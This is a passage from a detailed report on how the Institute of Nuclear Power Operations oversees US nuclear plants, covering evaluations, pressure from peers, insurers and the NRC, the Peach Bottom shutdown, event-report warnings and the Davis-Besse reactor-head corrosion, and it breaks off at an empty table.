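Most reviewers who know where to look for problems learned to do so in the nuclear industry, so they may overlook a problem that every plant tolerates, such as a certain kind of small leak. The standards offer little protection against this, because the companies that run the plants help write them. INPO has an advisory council of people from outside the industry, but it advises INPO's managers and board and does not evaluate plants. Even at the regulator, some people have a similar background. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said at the NRC conference that he had worked for a nuclear utility and INPO as well as the NRC. A career like this teaches a person a lot about nuclear plants, but it also makes it easier to mistake the industry's habits for good practice.

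The plant also knows roughly when the team will come, so managers can postpone an awkward job, tidy the workshop and put their best crew in the simulator. But they can't easily hide a long history of breakdowns or teach a weak crew in a month how to handle emergencies, so an announced visit probably reveals more about lasting faults than about everyday discipline.

A plant may also get worse after the team leaves. Before INPO began monitoring all US plants continuously in July 2014, nearly a dozen, on average, declined within a few years of an evaluation, according to WANO (2017). INPO's monitoring leaders now review the plants' results together twice a quarter, and INPO sends each US plant a summary of its assessment just as often. If a plant is slipping, INPO agrees a plan with its managers and may send people to help. Robert Willard, INPO's chief executive, said in March 2026 that INPO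 now takes a continuous view of plants instead of "a view every couple of years".

Monitoring makes it harder for a decline to go unnoticed, but much of the data comes from the plants themselves. INPO also uses the data to decide which plants need less attention. Place said in January 2026 that nearly 70 per cent of stations were in the category that gets the least attention, and that INPO wanted 90 per cent there by 2030. This lets INPO focus on the plants that need the most help, but it relies on the data or the few people who still visit to reveal when a good plant starts to decline.

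Slow physical decay is especially easy to miss, because a team that watches people work for a limited time sees only some of the equipment and may never look inside it. The NRC learned this at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the relief valve had stuck in 1977. In July and August 1984, the NRC sent a team there to examine how well managers controlled operations, maintenance, testing and training. The team did not foresee the equipment failures that later combined with operators' mistakes to disable the feedwater system, which helps carry heat away from the reactor. The NRC had known about a weakness in the system's design since 1979 and had recommended an extra pump, but it had given the company time to study alternatives, and the pump had still not been installed when the system failed.

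The NRC concluded that it had to examine the hardware. It replaced this type of inspection with one in which inspectors follow a single safety system from design through installation and testing, and look at the managers only after finding a fault. Although the failed inspection was the NRC's, NRC staff had told GAO how similar the two methods were, so INPO's evaluations at the time probably had the same weakness.

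INPO has tried to fill the gap with separate visits by specialists, who typically spend a week preparing and a week at the plant. It made 54 of these visits in 2006 and acknowledged that the specialists had expertise its ordinary evaluators usually lacked. The subjects of the visits tend to reflect recent problems in the industry. INPO began reviewing main generators in 2004, after the number of serious failures had doubled, stopped when performance improved, and resumed in 2016 when problems returned. In 2003, the year after Davis-Besse discovered its corroded reactor head, INPO began visits on corrosion by boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water of pressurized-water reactors.

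## What makes plant owners act on INPO's findings

INPO cannot fine a plant or order it to close. If its team reports that supervisors tolerate sloppy work, the company's chief executive can ignore the finding. Whether the company acts depends on how rival chief executives, its own directors, its insurer and the NRC respond.

### Grades read out to rivals

INPO holds a conference for chief executives every year, usually in November. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. Its January 2011 report describes a private session of the conference at which INPO's president told the heads of all 26 utilities the rating of every site. About 40 per cent of the country's 66 sites had a 1, the best rating. Another 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or a 4, which is seven to ten sites, few enough for every executive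 there to remember which utilities ran them.

A chief executive whose plant was rated 4 had to explain the rating on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants rated 1, and a former chief nuclear officer compared that rating to an Academy Award.

Investors and customers never see INPO's ratings, so without pressure from his peers, a chief executive with a bad plant might have nobody to answer to. His peers understand what a rating of 4 means and, as Rees argued, they would suffer from an accident at his plant. Some also offer to lend him staff.

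The evidence for all this is detailed but second-hand. INPO's 2007 report says only that each chief executive learns their own plant's rating in private, and nobody has published a record of what any of them did after a poor rating in November.

### Going over the chief executive's head

If a member ignores INPO's findings or keeps performing badly, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the member's chief executive, then if necessary with the member's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, but as of 2007 it had never needed to.

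The board matters because it can dismiss the chief executive. INPO's letters to boards are confidential, but one ended up in the NRC's public files, so writing to the board is the best documented of INPO's methods. The letter concerned Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, and would probably have stayed private if the plant had been in less trouble. Companies that complied after a private conversation left no similar public record.

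### The insurer

Plant owners insure against decontamination costs, lost output and damage to their own plants through their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NRC rules require owners to carry property insurance, so a company that lost its cover would soon have a problem with its licence.

Plants with top ratings pay NEIL lower premiums, according to the oil spill commission, which called this a "tremendous financial incentive." The commission didn't publish any premiums, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad rating costs a plant more than the repairs that would improve it.

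NEIL also expects its policyholders to belong to INPO. A company that left would have to notify NEIL promptly and show how it would arrange equivalent oversight. None has ever left, and the commission thought that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover if one did. INPO likewise expected a suspended member to have trouble getting insurance. Nobody has had to carry out this threat, and it is too drastic for everyday use, since an insurer would hardly cancel a policy over a backlog of repairs. The threat keeps companies in INPO, but the pressure to fix smaller problems has to come from premiums.

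### Paying for each other's accidents

The Price-Anderson Act limits what plant owners must pay the public after an accident. Since Congress amended it in 1975, it has also made the owners of all the other reactors contribute once the damaged plant's liability insurance runs out. Devanney, who writes a blog on the economics of nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it drove the utilities to found INPO after Three Mile Island.

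That is doubtful, because in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident. A company with two reactors risked $10 million, which was little compared with losing a reactor or the public's permission to run any. Congress raised the limit to $63 million per reactor in 1988, and later increases have taken it to roughly $160 million. A company with 20 reactors could now owe about $3.2 billion for another company's accident, so it has a financial reason to care about the worst plant in the country.

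But the charge is the same whether an owner's plants are all rated 1 or rated 4. It gives companies a reason to want INPO to be strict with their rivals and does little to make them fix their own plants. The law specifies the amounts, but it is an inference that they affect what companies do.

### The regulator behind the institute

The NRC does not depend only on the results that plants choose to show it. If INPO learns of a defect that the law requires someone to report, INPO must make sure that the NRC hears of it. The oil spill commission went further and wrote that INPO notifies the NRC of any serious problems it finds at a particular plant.

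A company that ignores INPO therefore risks drawing the attention of the NRC, which can close its plant, but it is less clear how large that risk has been. Robert Willard, INPO's chief executive, told the NRC conference in March 2026 that INPO had not been very transparent with the regulator 13 years earlier, and that it now shares much more of its view of the industry's performance. If he is right, INPO was telling the NRC less around 2013 than the commission's account suggests.

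### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down the two working reactors at Peach Bottom. Earlier that month the NRC had received information that operators sometimes slept on duty, played video games or left the control room unattended, Stello (1988) told its commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*.

INPO had been warning Philadelphia Electric for more than two years. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, listed the warnings in a letter to a committee of the company's directors. Austin, then the company's president, forwarded a copy to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

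INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom began with an evaluation in December 1984. INPO told the two most senior executives that the plant was declining and that its managers were unwilling to confront people who did poor work. The managers believed head office would overrule them if they tried. INPO came back early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". Everett and his colleagues were so defensive at the closing meeting that INPO sent another letter about it.

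In April 1986 Pate met the two executives privately. Operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the chain reaction, and the company had not trained them on similar mistakes at other plants. An evaluation that October found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

The company responded by drawing up an improvement programme in 1985 and a more comprehensive one in 1986, and by reorganising its management. Late in 1986 it hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them and kept at least one out of the area around the controls. The engineers complained to the company's managers and, when that changed nothing, went to the NRC.

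After the shutdown, INPO set up a panel of five people from the industry, at the company's request, to advise on recovery. In August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without first reviewing it properly with the panel. Pate told the directors' committee that month that the plan might well get the plant restarted, but that the underlying problems were at head office and any improvement was unlikely to last. In September a senior NRC official similarly complained to a panel member that the company was trying to blame the operators for everything.

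INPO evaluated the plant again that September and gave it another 5. When INPO presented the results of that evaluation and of a visit to head office, Everett asked, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In December INPO asked to see what the company's own investigators had collected. The company resisted strongly before agreeing. The material was a seven-inch stack of interview records, with no summary or conclusions. Witnesses described fights with rubber bands and paper balls in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

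In a letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at head office accountable. He asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC, and he enclosed a copy for every director.

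On 29 January, Austin wrote in his covering note to the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues, though he accepted that senior management was responsible. He resigned five days later, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In mid-February a neighbouring utility lent Philadelphia Electric a senior executive, Corbin McNeill, to run its nuclear operations, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Co. Realignment of Nuclear Management* (1988). On 7 March the company announced that Everett would retire after its annual meeting in April and that McNeill would stay permanently, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). That summer the NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the agency's history according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The reactors were still shut in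 March 1989.

#### How much INPO achieved before the shutdown

INPO diagnosed the problem correctly in December 1984, 27 months before the NRC's order. It found that nobody at the plant corrected bad work because nobody expected support from management. Its warnings led to improvement programmes and a reorganisation, but operators continued to sleep on duty.

INPO's teams don't seem to have discovered the sleeping either. They had caught some junior operators reading unauthorised material, but the six engineers who sat through ordinary shifts learned the rest. Pate thought outsiders like these undermined the plant's own managers, and he advised the company to cut back its plans to bring in more. He had a point that they could blur responsibility, but without the engineers the NRC might not have found out when it did.

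The other pressures were no more effective in those years. NEIL had been entitled to Peach Bottom's evaluation reports since November 1984 and could have read about the plant's 5 rating, but Pate's list of 31 events includes no action by the insurer or other chief executives before the shutdown. The NRC did no better while it relied on criticism and small fines. It issued three fines in 1983 and 1984 and a scathing assessment in June 1986. In November 1986 its chairman met Everett privately to express concern.

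Documents from the time show that the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom shutdown after a tip about the operators, and that the plant kept running for more than a year after INPO first rated it 5. The oil spill commission instead says that INPO's concerns prompted the order and that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown.

INPO had influence once the plant was closed. The company was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart, and Pate told the directors that their own executives were the problem. The timing of Austin's resignation suggests that the letter mattered, but INPO cannot take all the credit, because the NRC had rejected the company's explanation months earlier. Devanney believes that plants would run no worse if the NRC disappeared tomorrow, because INPO would make sure of it. But between 1984 and 1987, INPO could not get the company to change how it ran Peach Bottom.

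The commission reports that the case gave INPO a reputation for "clout" throughout the industry. Later chief executives may well have given in sooner because they remembered Everett. If so, some of INPO's authority came from an order that only the NRC could give.

### Did the plants get better?

US nuclear plants improved by a wide margin between the early 1980s and 2007. INPO reported in 2007 that the typical plant of the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of the electricity it would have produced at full power all year, a measure called the capacity factor. It also had six automatic scrams a year, which are emergency shutdowns triggered by the reactor's protective systems. By 2007 the median capacity factor was above 91 per cent and most plants went a whole year without an automatic scram. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to a seventh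 of their earlier level.

It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined at the start, so there are no American plants outside INPO for comparison. INPO also began work just as the NRC was imposing new rules on equipment, control rooms and training after Three Mile Island. Those rules presumably made plants safer, but plants had to shut down to make the required changes, which lowered capacity factors in the years INPO uses as its baseline. Part of the later rise came from the end of those shutdowns.

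Owners also closed some of their worst reactors, which raised the average without improving any plant. Devanney attributes much of the 1980s increase to demand. Utilities had built too many power stations, and as consumption caught up they needed more of what the reactors could produce. Although he is otherwise a harsh critic of INPO, he credits it with much of the rest, including shorter refuelling outages.

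Under deregulation, from the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half the country's reactors to companies that earned money only when they had power to sell, and a few large owners bought many of them. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared these reactors before and after the change with reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. They found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter and less frequent.

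A 10 per cent gain at half the reactors raises the national average by about 5 per cent. The rise from 63 to 91 is an increase of 44 per cent, so deregulation can explain only a small part of it. INPO could explain much of the rest, but so could the NRC's rules, better equipment and ordinary experience.

Capacity factors measure only production, and a plant can produce well while a dangerous problem develops, as Davis-Besse's operators discovered in 2002. Hausman (2014) looked at safety more directly in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, using a similar comparison of reactors that were sold with reactors that were not. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved. All these reactors belonged to INPO throughout, so neither study can isolate INPO's effect. But both show that an owner's financial interest can improve a plant without any change in who inspects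 it.

The closest to a direct estimate is 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Camacho, it modelled INPO's influence on the country's plants and found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But there was no comparison group, so the result depends on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

The effect of INPO's special visits is similarly hard to judge. Before its visits on main generators began, unplanned scrams caused by generators had risen from about two a year across the industry to around five, and by 2007 INPO thought the trend had stabilised. The visits may have helped, but when failures are unusually common, they often fall afterwards even without intervention.

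Jeff Place, the INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs a plant roughly $10 million. Owners therefore have a financial reason to follow INPO's advice on avoiding scrams, even without the threat of embarrassment in front of rivals. The other pressures matter most when acting on a finding costs money and earns none, as with a worn part in a backup system that the plant may never need.

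INPO probably made plants safer, since it found faults and checked on the repairs, but nobody has measured by how much. The oil spill commission wrote that INPO "does appear" to have helped. It also noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had criticised INPO for not being rigorous enough at some plants and had questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

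### Self-policing with less behind it

The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in Canada in 1985, after a leak of toxic gas killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members promise to improve their health, safety and environmental performance. The oil spill commission considered the programme a success and credited the peer pressure that executives of leading companies put on laggards at industry meetings.

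*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tracked toxic emissions from American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, adjusted for size and type of business, and compared companies in the industry's Responsible Care programme with companies outside it. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation without changing how they operate.

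The companies reported the emissions figures themselves, and the figures don't measure accidents. But the result is evidence against the idea that executives will hold one another to a standard merely by meeting. Executives can only put pressure on a poor performer if they know who it is. INPO's members know because a team has visited every plant and rated it numerically, and the chemical companies had nothing comparable in those years.

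American electric utilities have done worse under a weaker scheme. When political opposition blocked regulation of the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations, they relied on a voluntary action plan, and the federal environmental regulator stepped back. In 2008 a dam owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority gave way in eastern Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The Authority also runs nuclear plants and belongs to INPO, and its nuclear business was under close scrutiny while it largely policed itself on coal ash.

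Japan had peer review before the Fukushima accident of 2011. Its nuclear industry began sending reviewers to members' sites after a fatal accident at a fuel plant in 1999, and in 2005 it moved the work to the new Japan Nuclear Technology Institute. These reviewers had less support from regulators than INPO's did. The Japanese parliament's investigation found in 2012 that the companies had captured the regulators who were supposed to oversee them, so an operator that ignored its peers had little to fear from the state. Later that year the industry replaced the institute with a stronger one modelled on INPO.

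Weak pressure was only part of the problem at Fukushima. The plant's defences were too low for the tsunami, and peer reviewers at the time mostly examined how people ran a plant and gave much less attention to whether its design suited the site. Stricter reviewers with the same brief could also have missed the low defences.

### The start-ups of 2026

INPO's methods suit large utilities that have run reactors for decades. In April 2026 Camacho asked the nine companies in a US government programme for new reactor designs whether they would join INPO. Only Natura Resources was already taking part in INPO's supplier programme, which Oklo hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy called membership possible, two others replied without answering, and two did not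 reply.

Place's account was more encouraging. He told Camacho that INPO had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five, which together made up most of the leading newcomers. In July TerraPower, which had been in the supplier programme, became the first advanced reactor company to become a full member, Nuclear News reported.

The start-ups' hesitation is understandable, since little of what motivates a utility applies to them yet. A company without a plant has no rating to be ashamed of and no insurance premium to reduce. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work for the NRC, told Camacho that newcomers haven't seen what INPO does for reliability and tend to regard it as more red tape. Devanney argues that they also have reason to be wary because the big utilities control INPO and don't want to welcome competitors, though TerraPower's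 admission to INPO counts a little against that.

Pressure on these companies should grow as they start to build. Insurers consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, so a start-up's insurer may ask it the same question INPO has been asking. That pressure would come late, because several of these companies hoped to have a reactor running by July 2026, and habits form early in a new plant.

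Meanwhile the NRC is planning fewer inspections. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said at the NRC conference that he was confident in the changes because of the existing plants' record and INPO's part in it. The companies that run those plants have let INPO in for more than four decades. Even for them, INPO's criticism may not be enough, since it changed little at Peach Bottom until the NRC shut the plant down. A start-up outside INPO would get lighter regulation because of other companies' record, though no rivals would be checking its plants.

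## How one plant's failure becomes a warning to the others

A start-up that stays out of INPO avoids its inspections, but also misses much of what other plants have learned from their failures. INPO collects reports of failures from every US plant, works out which ones matter to other plants and sends out warnings. INPO first called this work the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) and now calls it the Operating Experience Program. Nobody did this work in 1977, when a valve stuck at Davis-Besse and no warning reached Three Mile Island.

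### From a scratched cylinder to a binding recommendation

Nuclear plants keep diesel generators to power their safety equipment if the grid fails. In 2007 INPO described how one plant had found scratches worn into a generator cylinder, which could have stopped the generator from working. The plant reported the damage, and others used the report to inspect their own generators before anything broke down. Plants often have similar components in their safety systems, so damage at one is a good reason to check the others. INPO didn't say how many plants inspected their generators or what they found.

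According to INPO's 2025 account in the NRC report, a plant files such a report in a shared database. It must send a provisional record within six business days of discovering the problem for the most urgent events, and within about a month for less urgent ones. For a routine event, it has 90 days to send a complete record. In 2007, plants typically reported events in less than 50 days. They could also post news of an unusual situation on Nuclear Network, INPO's online exchange, which reached all its users at once, so the plant didn't have to answer the same questions repeatedly.

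INPO's analysts screen each report, tag it by subject and judge how significant it is. Most reports stay in the database, where members can search for them. As of 2007, INPO turned reports with wider lessons into one of three grades of notice. Plants were supposed to review the two lower grades, Significant Event Notifications and Significant Event Reports, and act as they saw fit. The most serious matters went into Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs), whose recommendations every plant had to evaluate and act on. Recent SOERs had covered loss of grid power, transformers and lifting heavy loads, among other subjects.

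By 2014, INPO was issuing INPO Event Reports instead, which now have four levels.

| Level | What it covers | What plants have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant events, a critically important issue or a worsening trend | Act on the recommendations |
| 2 | Events or a worsening trend with consequences for safety or reliability at many plants | Act on the recommendations |
| 3 | Important events and their lessons | Review it and act if appropriate; it has no recommendations |
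| 4 | Analysis of notable trends in equipment failures, human error or other problems | Review it and act if appropriate; it has no recommendations |

The main change is that plants now have to act on the top two grades, whereas in 2007 they had to act only on SOERs.

US plants were filing more than 2,000 reports a year in 2007, or about 30 to 40 each. INPO doesn't say in its accounts how many of these became notices, but the report numbers give some indication. One SOER from 2002 is numbered 02-4, and a Level 1 report from 2014 is numbered 14-20. If INPO numbers its reports in order each year, it issued at least four SOERs in 2002 and at least 20 event reports, presumably of all levels, in 2014. Even ten SOERs a year would be only one for every 200 reports filed at the 2007 rate. INPO's 2025 account has no newer figure for filings. A change in the number would be hard to interpret, because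 plants file more reports when more things go wrong and also when they become more candid.

Because mechanics may never open the database of warnings, INPO also writes short briefings on jobs that plants do repeatedly. A supervisor can use them to tell the crew, just before a job starts, what has gone wrong elsewhere.

### Checking that plants acted

After INPO sends out binding recommendations, its evaluators visit each plant to check whether it acted on them and whether the action worked. They found the failing transformer this way, at a plant that had already received the warning.

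After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, INPO issued several reports with recommendations designed to fit the NRC's requirements. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Ninth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, it used plant evaluations, emergency management reviews and document reviews at its own office to confirm that plants had done the work. Peer reviewers still check that plants are keeping it up. A visitor can easily verify part of the industry's response by counting equipment, since each site must keep one set of portable pumps, generators and other emergency equipment for every reactor, plus a spare set.

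Many of INPO's recent warnings are harder to check because they concern how people work. In 2014, after a rise in significant events involving engineering, it issued a Level 1 report called "Integrated Risk—Healthy Technical Conscience". A worsening trend in plant operations in 2016 led to another, "Line of Sight to the Reactor Core". An evaluator can confirm that a plant has tested its transformers but has to judge whether its engineers have a healthy technical conscience. INPO says that engineering began to improve immediately after the first report and that the second reversed the trend in operations, but it gives no figures for either claim.

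The industry can also bind its members by vote. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), its trade association, puts a proposed programme to the utilities' chief nuclear officers, and if 80 per cent agree, all of them have to carry it out. Tony Pietrangelo, an NEI vice president, called these votes the industry's "silver bullet", according to the transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 546th Meeting* (2007). Two weeks before the meeting, the officers had voted for a programme on lifting heavy loads, the subject of a recent INPO SOER. The vote gets the officers, who control staff and money, to commit both in front of their peers, which an INPO recommendation doesn't do.

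### Where a warning gets lost

INPO cannot warn other plants about a problem that nobody reports. The reporting deadlines start when a plant discovers an event, so they have no effect if nobody recognises the event. If a mechanic replaces a scratched cylinder and closes the job without reporting it, the generator is fixed but other plants learn nothing. When operators slept on duty at Peach Bottom, there was no equipment failure to report, and the people who knew most about it had good reason to keep quiet.

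Plants also have a reason not to report doubtful cases. INPO decides which plants need more attention partly by the number of events at each, so a plant that reports every minor problem may look worse than one that doesn't. This is a milder form of the conflict Wei and Heim described between learning from reports and punishing people for them.

Even if the plant reports the event, an analyst may rank it too low. Ranking events by the damage they did would have put the 1977 valve event near the bottom.

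Leaking fuel is a slower example. Bits of loose metal in a reactor's cooling water can wear holes in the tubes that contain the fuel. By 2007, the industry had set itself a goal of no leaks at all, and its guidelines already covered keeping debris out, but only as advice. At any given time, a small percentage of reactors had leaking fuel. INPO later noticed a worsening trend in failures caused by debris. In 2017 and 2018 it sent small teams to plants with recent fuel failures, and in 2019 it issued a Level 2 report that set a binding standard. Plants had known about the cause for at least 12 years before they had to act on it. The delay is defensible, since the leaks in 2007 were well within the NRC's limits, but it shows how long advice on a familiar problem can remain optional.

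A plant that receives a warning may decide that it doesn't apply. Even at Levels 1 and 2, INPO requires members only to evaluate the recommendations and take "appropriate" action. Plants need some discretion, because advice about a particular pump is useless to a plant that doesn't have one. But an engineer with a backlog will be tempted to find a difference between his pump and the one that failed. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, since plants don't publish their reasons. The closest documented case is again Peach Bottom, where the company had not trained operators on other plants' mistakes with control rods. Perhaps someone had judged those mistakes irrelevant, or perhaps nobody had passed the reports on.

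Start-ups with new kinds of reactor will find it easier to argue that warnings from older plants don't apply to them. Jeff Place, the INPO executive, told Gallier that the equipment outside the reactor is often very similar, and that people can make errors at any plant. He is probably right about pumps and turbines, but it is less clear how much a company with a gas-cooled reactor can learn from reports about fuel that sits in water.

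Finally, a plant may record a recommendation as complete when little has changed. The best published evidence concerns technical guidance rather than an SOER. In the early 1990s, cracks in boiling-water reactor vessels and the parts inside them were causing plants to lose a lot of output. The industry wrote detailed guidance on inspecting and repairing the damage, and every utility committed to following it. INPO's specialists began checking plants' work in 2001, and an analysis of their 2005 visits found notable shortfalls. INPO told the executives responsible for the guidance and wrote to the whole industry. In 2006 its visitors found that managers were supervising the work better and that plants were departing from the guidance less often.

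INPO's checks don't catch everything either. Between evaluations, a plant can neglect a recommendation for a long time before anyone asks about it. INPO staff checked some of the Fukushima work by reading documents at INPO's office, which is the method most likely to miss an action that a plant has recorded but not carried out.

A plant that acts on a warning may still need the same warning again later. INPO concluded from events in 2004 and early 2005 that operators were weak in the fundamentals of their job, and in 2006 it began offering plants extra help with them. In the autumn of 2016, when many of the operators had presumably changed, it found another worsening trend in the same area and made more than 20 special visits over the next two years. Equipment problems also recur. INPO had issued an SOER on transformers by 2007, but when emergency shutdowns became more frequent in late 2023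 and early 2024, its analysts found that main transformers were among the causes.

INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events" between 2021 and 2030. Place described these as precursors to more significant events. In January 2025 INPO called the goal challenging, but a year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten the annual target every year. Both statements may be true if the early targets were modest, but INPO's accounts don't include the targets or the number of events, so the public can't use them to judge whether the warnings work.

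### The database and its software

The current database, the Industry Reporting and Information System, holds event reports and data that plants submit monthly. In 2007 they submitted the data only quarterly. INPO lets the NRC use some of the database.

In 2014 INPO introduced a statistical model that turns a plant's data into a score corresponding to INPO's own rating, to follow the plant's performance between visits. It later added neural networks, which it says made the model more accurate. By January 2026, according to Place, INPO was also using AI to tag incoming event reports by keyword to help it track trends. This could help with reports that analysts rank low, because ten minor failures of the same part may matter even if none does alone.

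Plants have begun to use similar software on the internal records they must keep of anything unusual. It searches for patterns that a person reading a few records at a time might miss, so it may find an event that nobody had thought to report.

INPO is also developing a language model for the nuclear industry with NEI and the Electric Power Research Institute. The model will draw on more than 40 years of INPO's data, material from both partners and the NRC's document archive. Place said the plan was to offer it first to the whole US industry, then to the foreign plants that INPO's Atlanta centre serves. An engineer who finds a scratched cylinder could then ask whether anyone had seen the same problem before, without having to guess how earlier reports described it.

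Place gave no error rates for any of these tools. Keyword tags also depend on what the reporter wrote. If the crew at Davis-Besse had reported only a stuck valve in 1977, software would have filed the report under valves, and the record would have omitted the more important lesson, that operators had misread the water level. Even better software can't verify that a plant has done what it recorded as complete, so somebody still has to visit and check.

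## The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve stuck in 1977, had every kind of oversight described so far. It belonged to INPO, NRC inspectors worked on the site, and by 2002 INPO and the NRC had issued about three dozen documents on leaks of reactor water and the corrosion they can cause. On 5 March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the water inside. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue to confront the US commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

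### How acid got through the steel

The reactor's lid, called the head, was made of carbon steel, measured 18 feet across and 6.63 inches thick, and weighed about 80 tons. The water beneath it was at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. Operators control the nuclear reaction partly with rods that enter from above through about 69 tubes, called nozzles, in the head. They also dissolve boric acid in the water because boron absorbs neutrons, which slows the reaction.

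The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can crack under stress in hot reactor water. A crack along the length of a nozzle lets water seep out. A crack around its circumference is more dangerous because the nozzle could break off and leave a four-inch hole. In either case, escaping water turns to steam and leaves its boric acid on top of the head. Stainless steel lines the inside of the head, but the outside is bare carbon steel, which boric acid can dissolve.

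Leaked acid corrodes steel much faster when it is wet. Tests that reproduced a leaking nozzle showed that acid in solution could remove about 4 inches of steel a year. At that rate it would get through a 6.63-inch head in about 20 months, less than the two years Davis-Besse ran between refuelling outages. The leak responsible could be too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly. Engineers had expected leaked acid to dry into crystals, which hardly corrode steel, because the head of a running reactor is hotter than 500°F.

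Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The NRC set up the task force in 2002 to find out why nobody had prevented the damage. Although the task force was investigating its own agency, its report severely criticizes both the NRC and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy.

Workers discovered the hole by accident. Inspectors had found cracks in several nozzles, and contractors were repairing nozzle 3 by machining part of it away. As they withdrew the machine, the nozzle tipped sideways, though more than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Staff examined the area around it and found a cavity covering about 20 to 30 square inches that went down to the liner. The liner was less than a third of an inch thick and was not designed to withstand the reactor's pressure. GAO reported that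 it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

If the liner had burst, the reactor would have lost its cooling water, and emergency systems would have had to keep the fuel from melting. Senator George Voinovich of Ohio was told that those systems would have protected the public. He then read in a newspaper that a FirstEnergy engineer had said the plant's emergency cooling would not have worked as designed. He demanded an explanation at a hearing in February 2003 (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2003). The engineer's statement makes it much less reassuring that the liner held, though it does not prove that the fuel would have melted.

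### A danger the industry had already considered

In 1991 a pressure test at the French reactor Bugey 3 revealed a leak through a cracked nozzle. US utilities then assessed the danger through their owners' groups, in which companies with the same make of reactor work together. In May 1993 the group for Babcock & Wilcox reactors, which included Davis-Besse, estimated that a crack would take at least six years to get through a nozzle. Acid could then corrode the head for another six years before the steel became thinner than the engineering code allowed. The owners' groups concluded that plant staff would notice the leaked acid during ordinary inspections long before that.

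The NRC agreed in November 1993, with a reservation about cracks around the nozzle. It also suggested that plants consider equipment that could detect much smaller leaks, but no US plant installed any for its nozzles. More than eight years before the discovery at Davis-Besse, the industry and its regulator had both described this kind of damage and concluded that it would be noticed in time.

That conclusion depended on the Babcock & Wilcox group's assumption that, at each refuelling outage, its members would repair leaks from the joints above the head, clean off the acid and look carefully at the metal. Neither the group nor the NRC checked that they did. In 1994 an engineer at Davis-Besse questioned whether the plant had dealt properly with its commitment on nozzle cracking. The company replied, in effect, that the NRC recommended the closer inspection but did not require it.

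The French regulator was much more cautious. It worried about corrosion of the head as well as cracks, and it considered computer models too unreliable to use for predicting which nozzles would crack. From the early 1990s, French plants had to remove the insulation and look at the head at every outage. They also had to test nozzles with electric currents, which can find a crack before it leaks. French operators began to compare the cost of all this inspection with the price of a new head, and one plant replaced its head after only about four years of operation.

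In the United States, tests at three plants in 1994 found only minor cracks or none. Two years later the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told the NRC that nozzle cracking was mainly an economic matter. The NRC disagreed but continued to accept visual inspections.

In the spring of 2001, Oconee 3 in South Carolina turned out to have extensive cracks running around several of its nozzles, a kind of cracking the US industry had thought improbable. The NRC asked the plants most at risk, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By the end of November, cracks had been found at every other Babcock & Wilcox reactor.

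FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling outage planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff prepared an order to shut the plant down by the end of December, but FirstEnergy sent more arguments, and the two sides settled on a shutdown date of 16 February. In return, FirstEnergy agreed to lower the temperature of the head and examine all the nozzles with instruments rather than only by eye.

### Rust in the filters

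The leak had probably been corroding the head for several years by then. Each time people at Davis-Besse saw the effects, they found a harmless explanation or worked around them.

| What staff saw | What they did about it |
|---|---|
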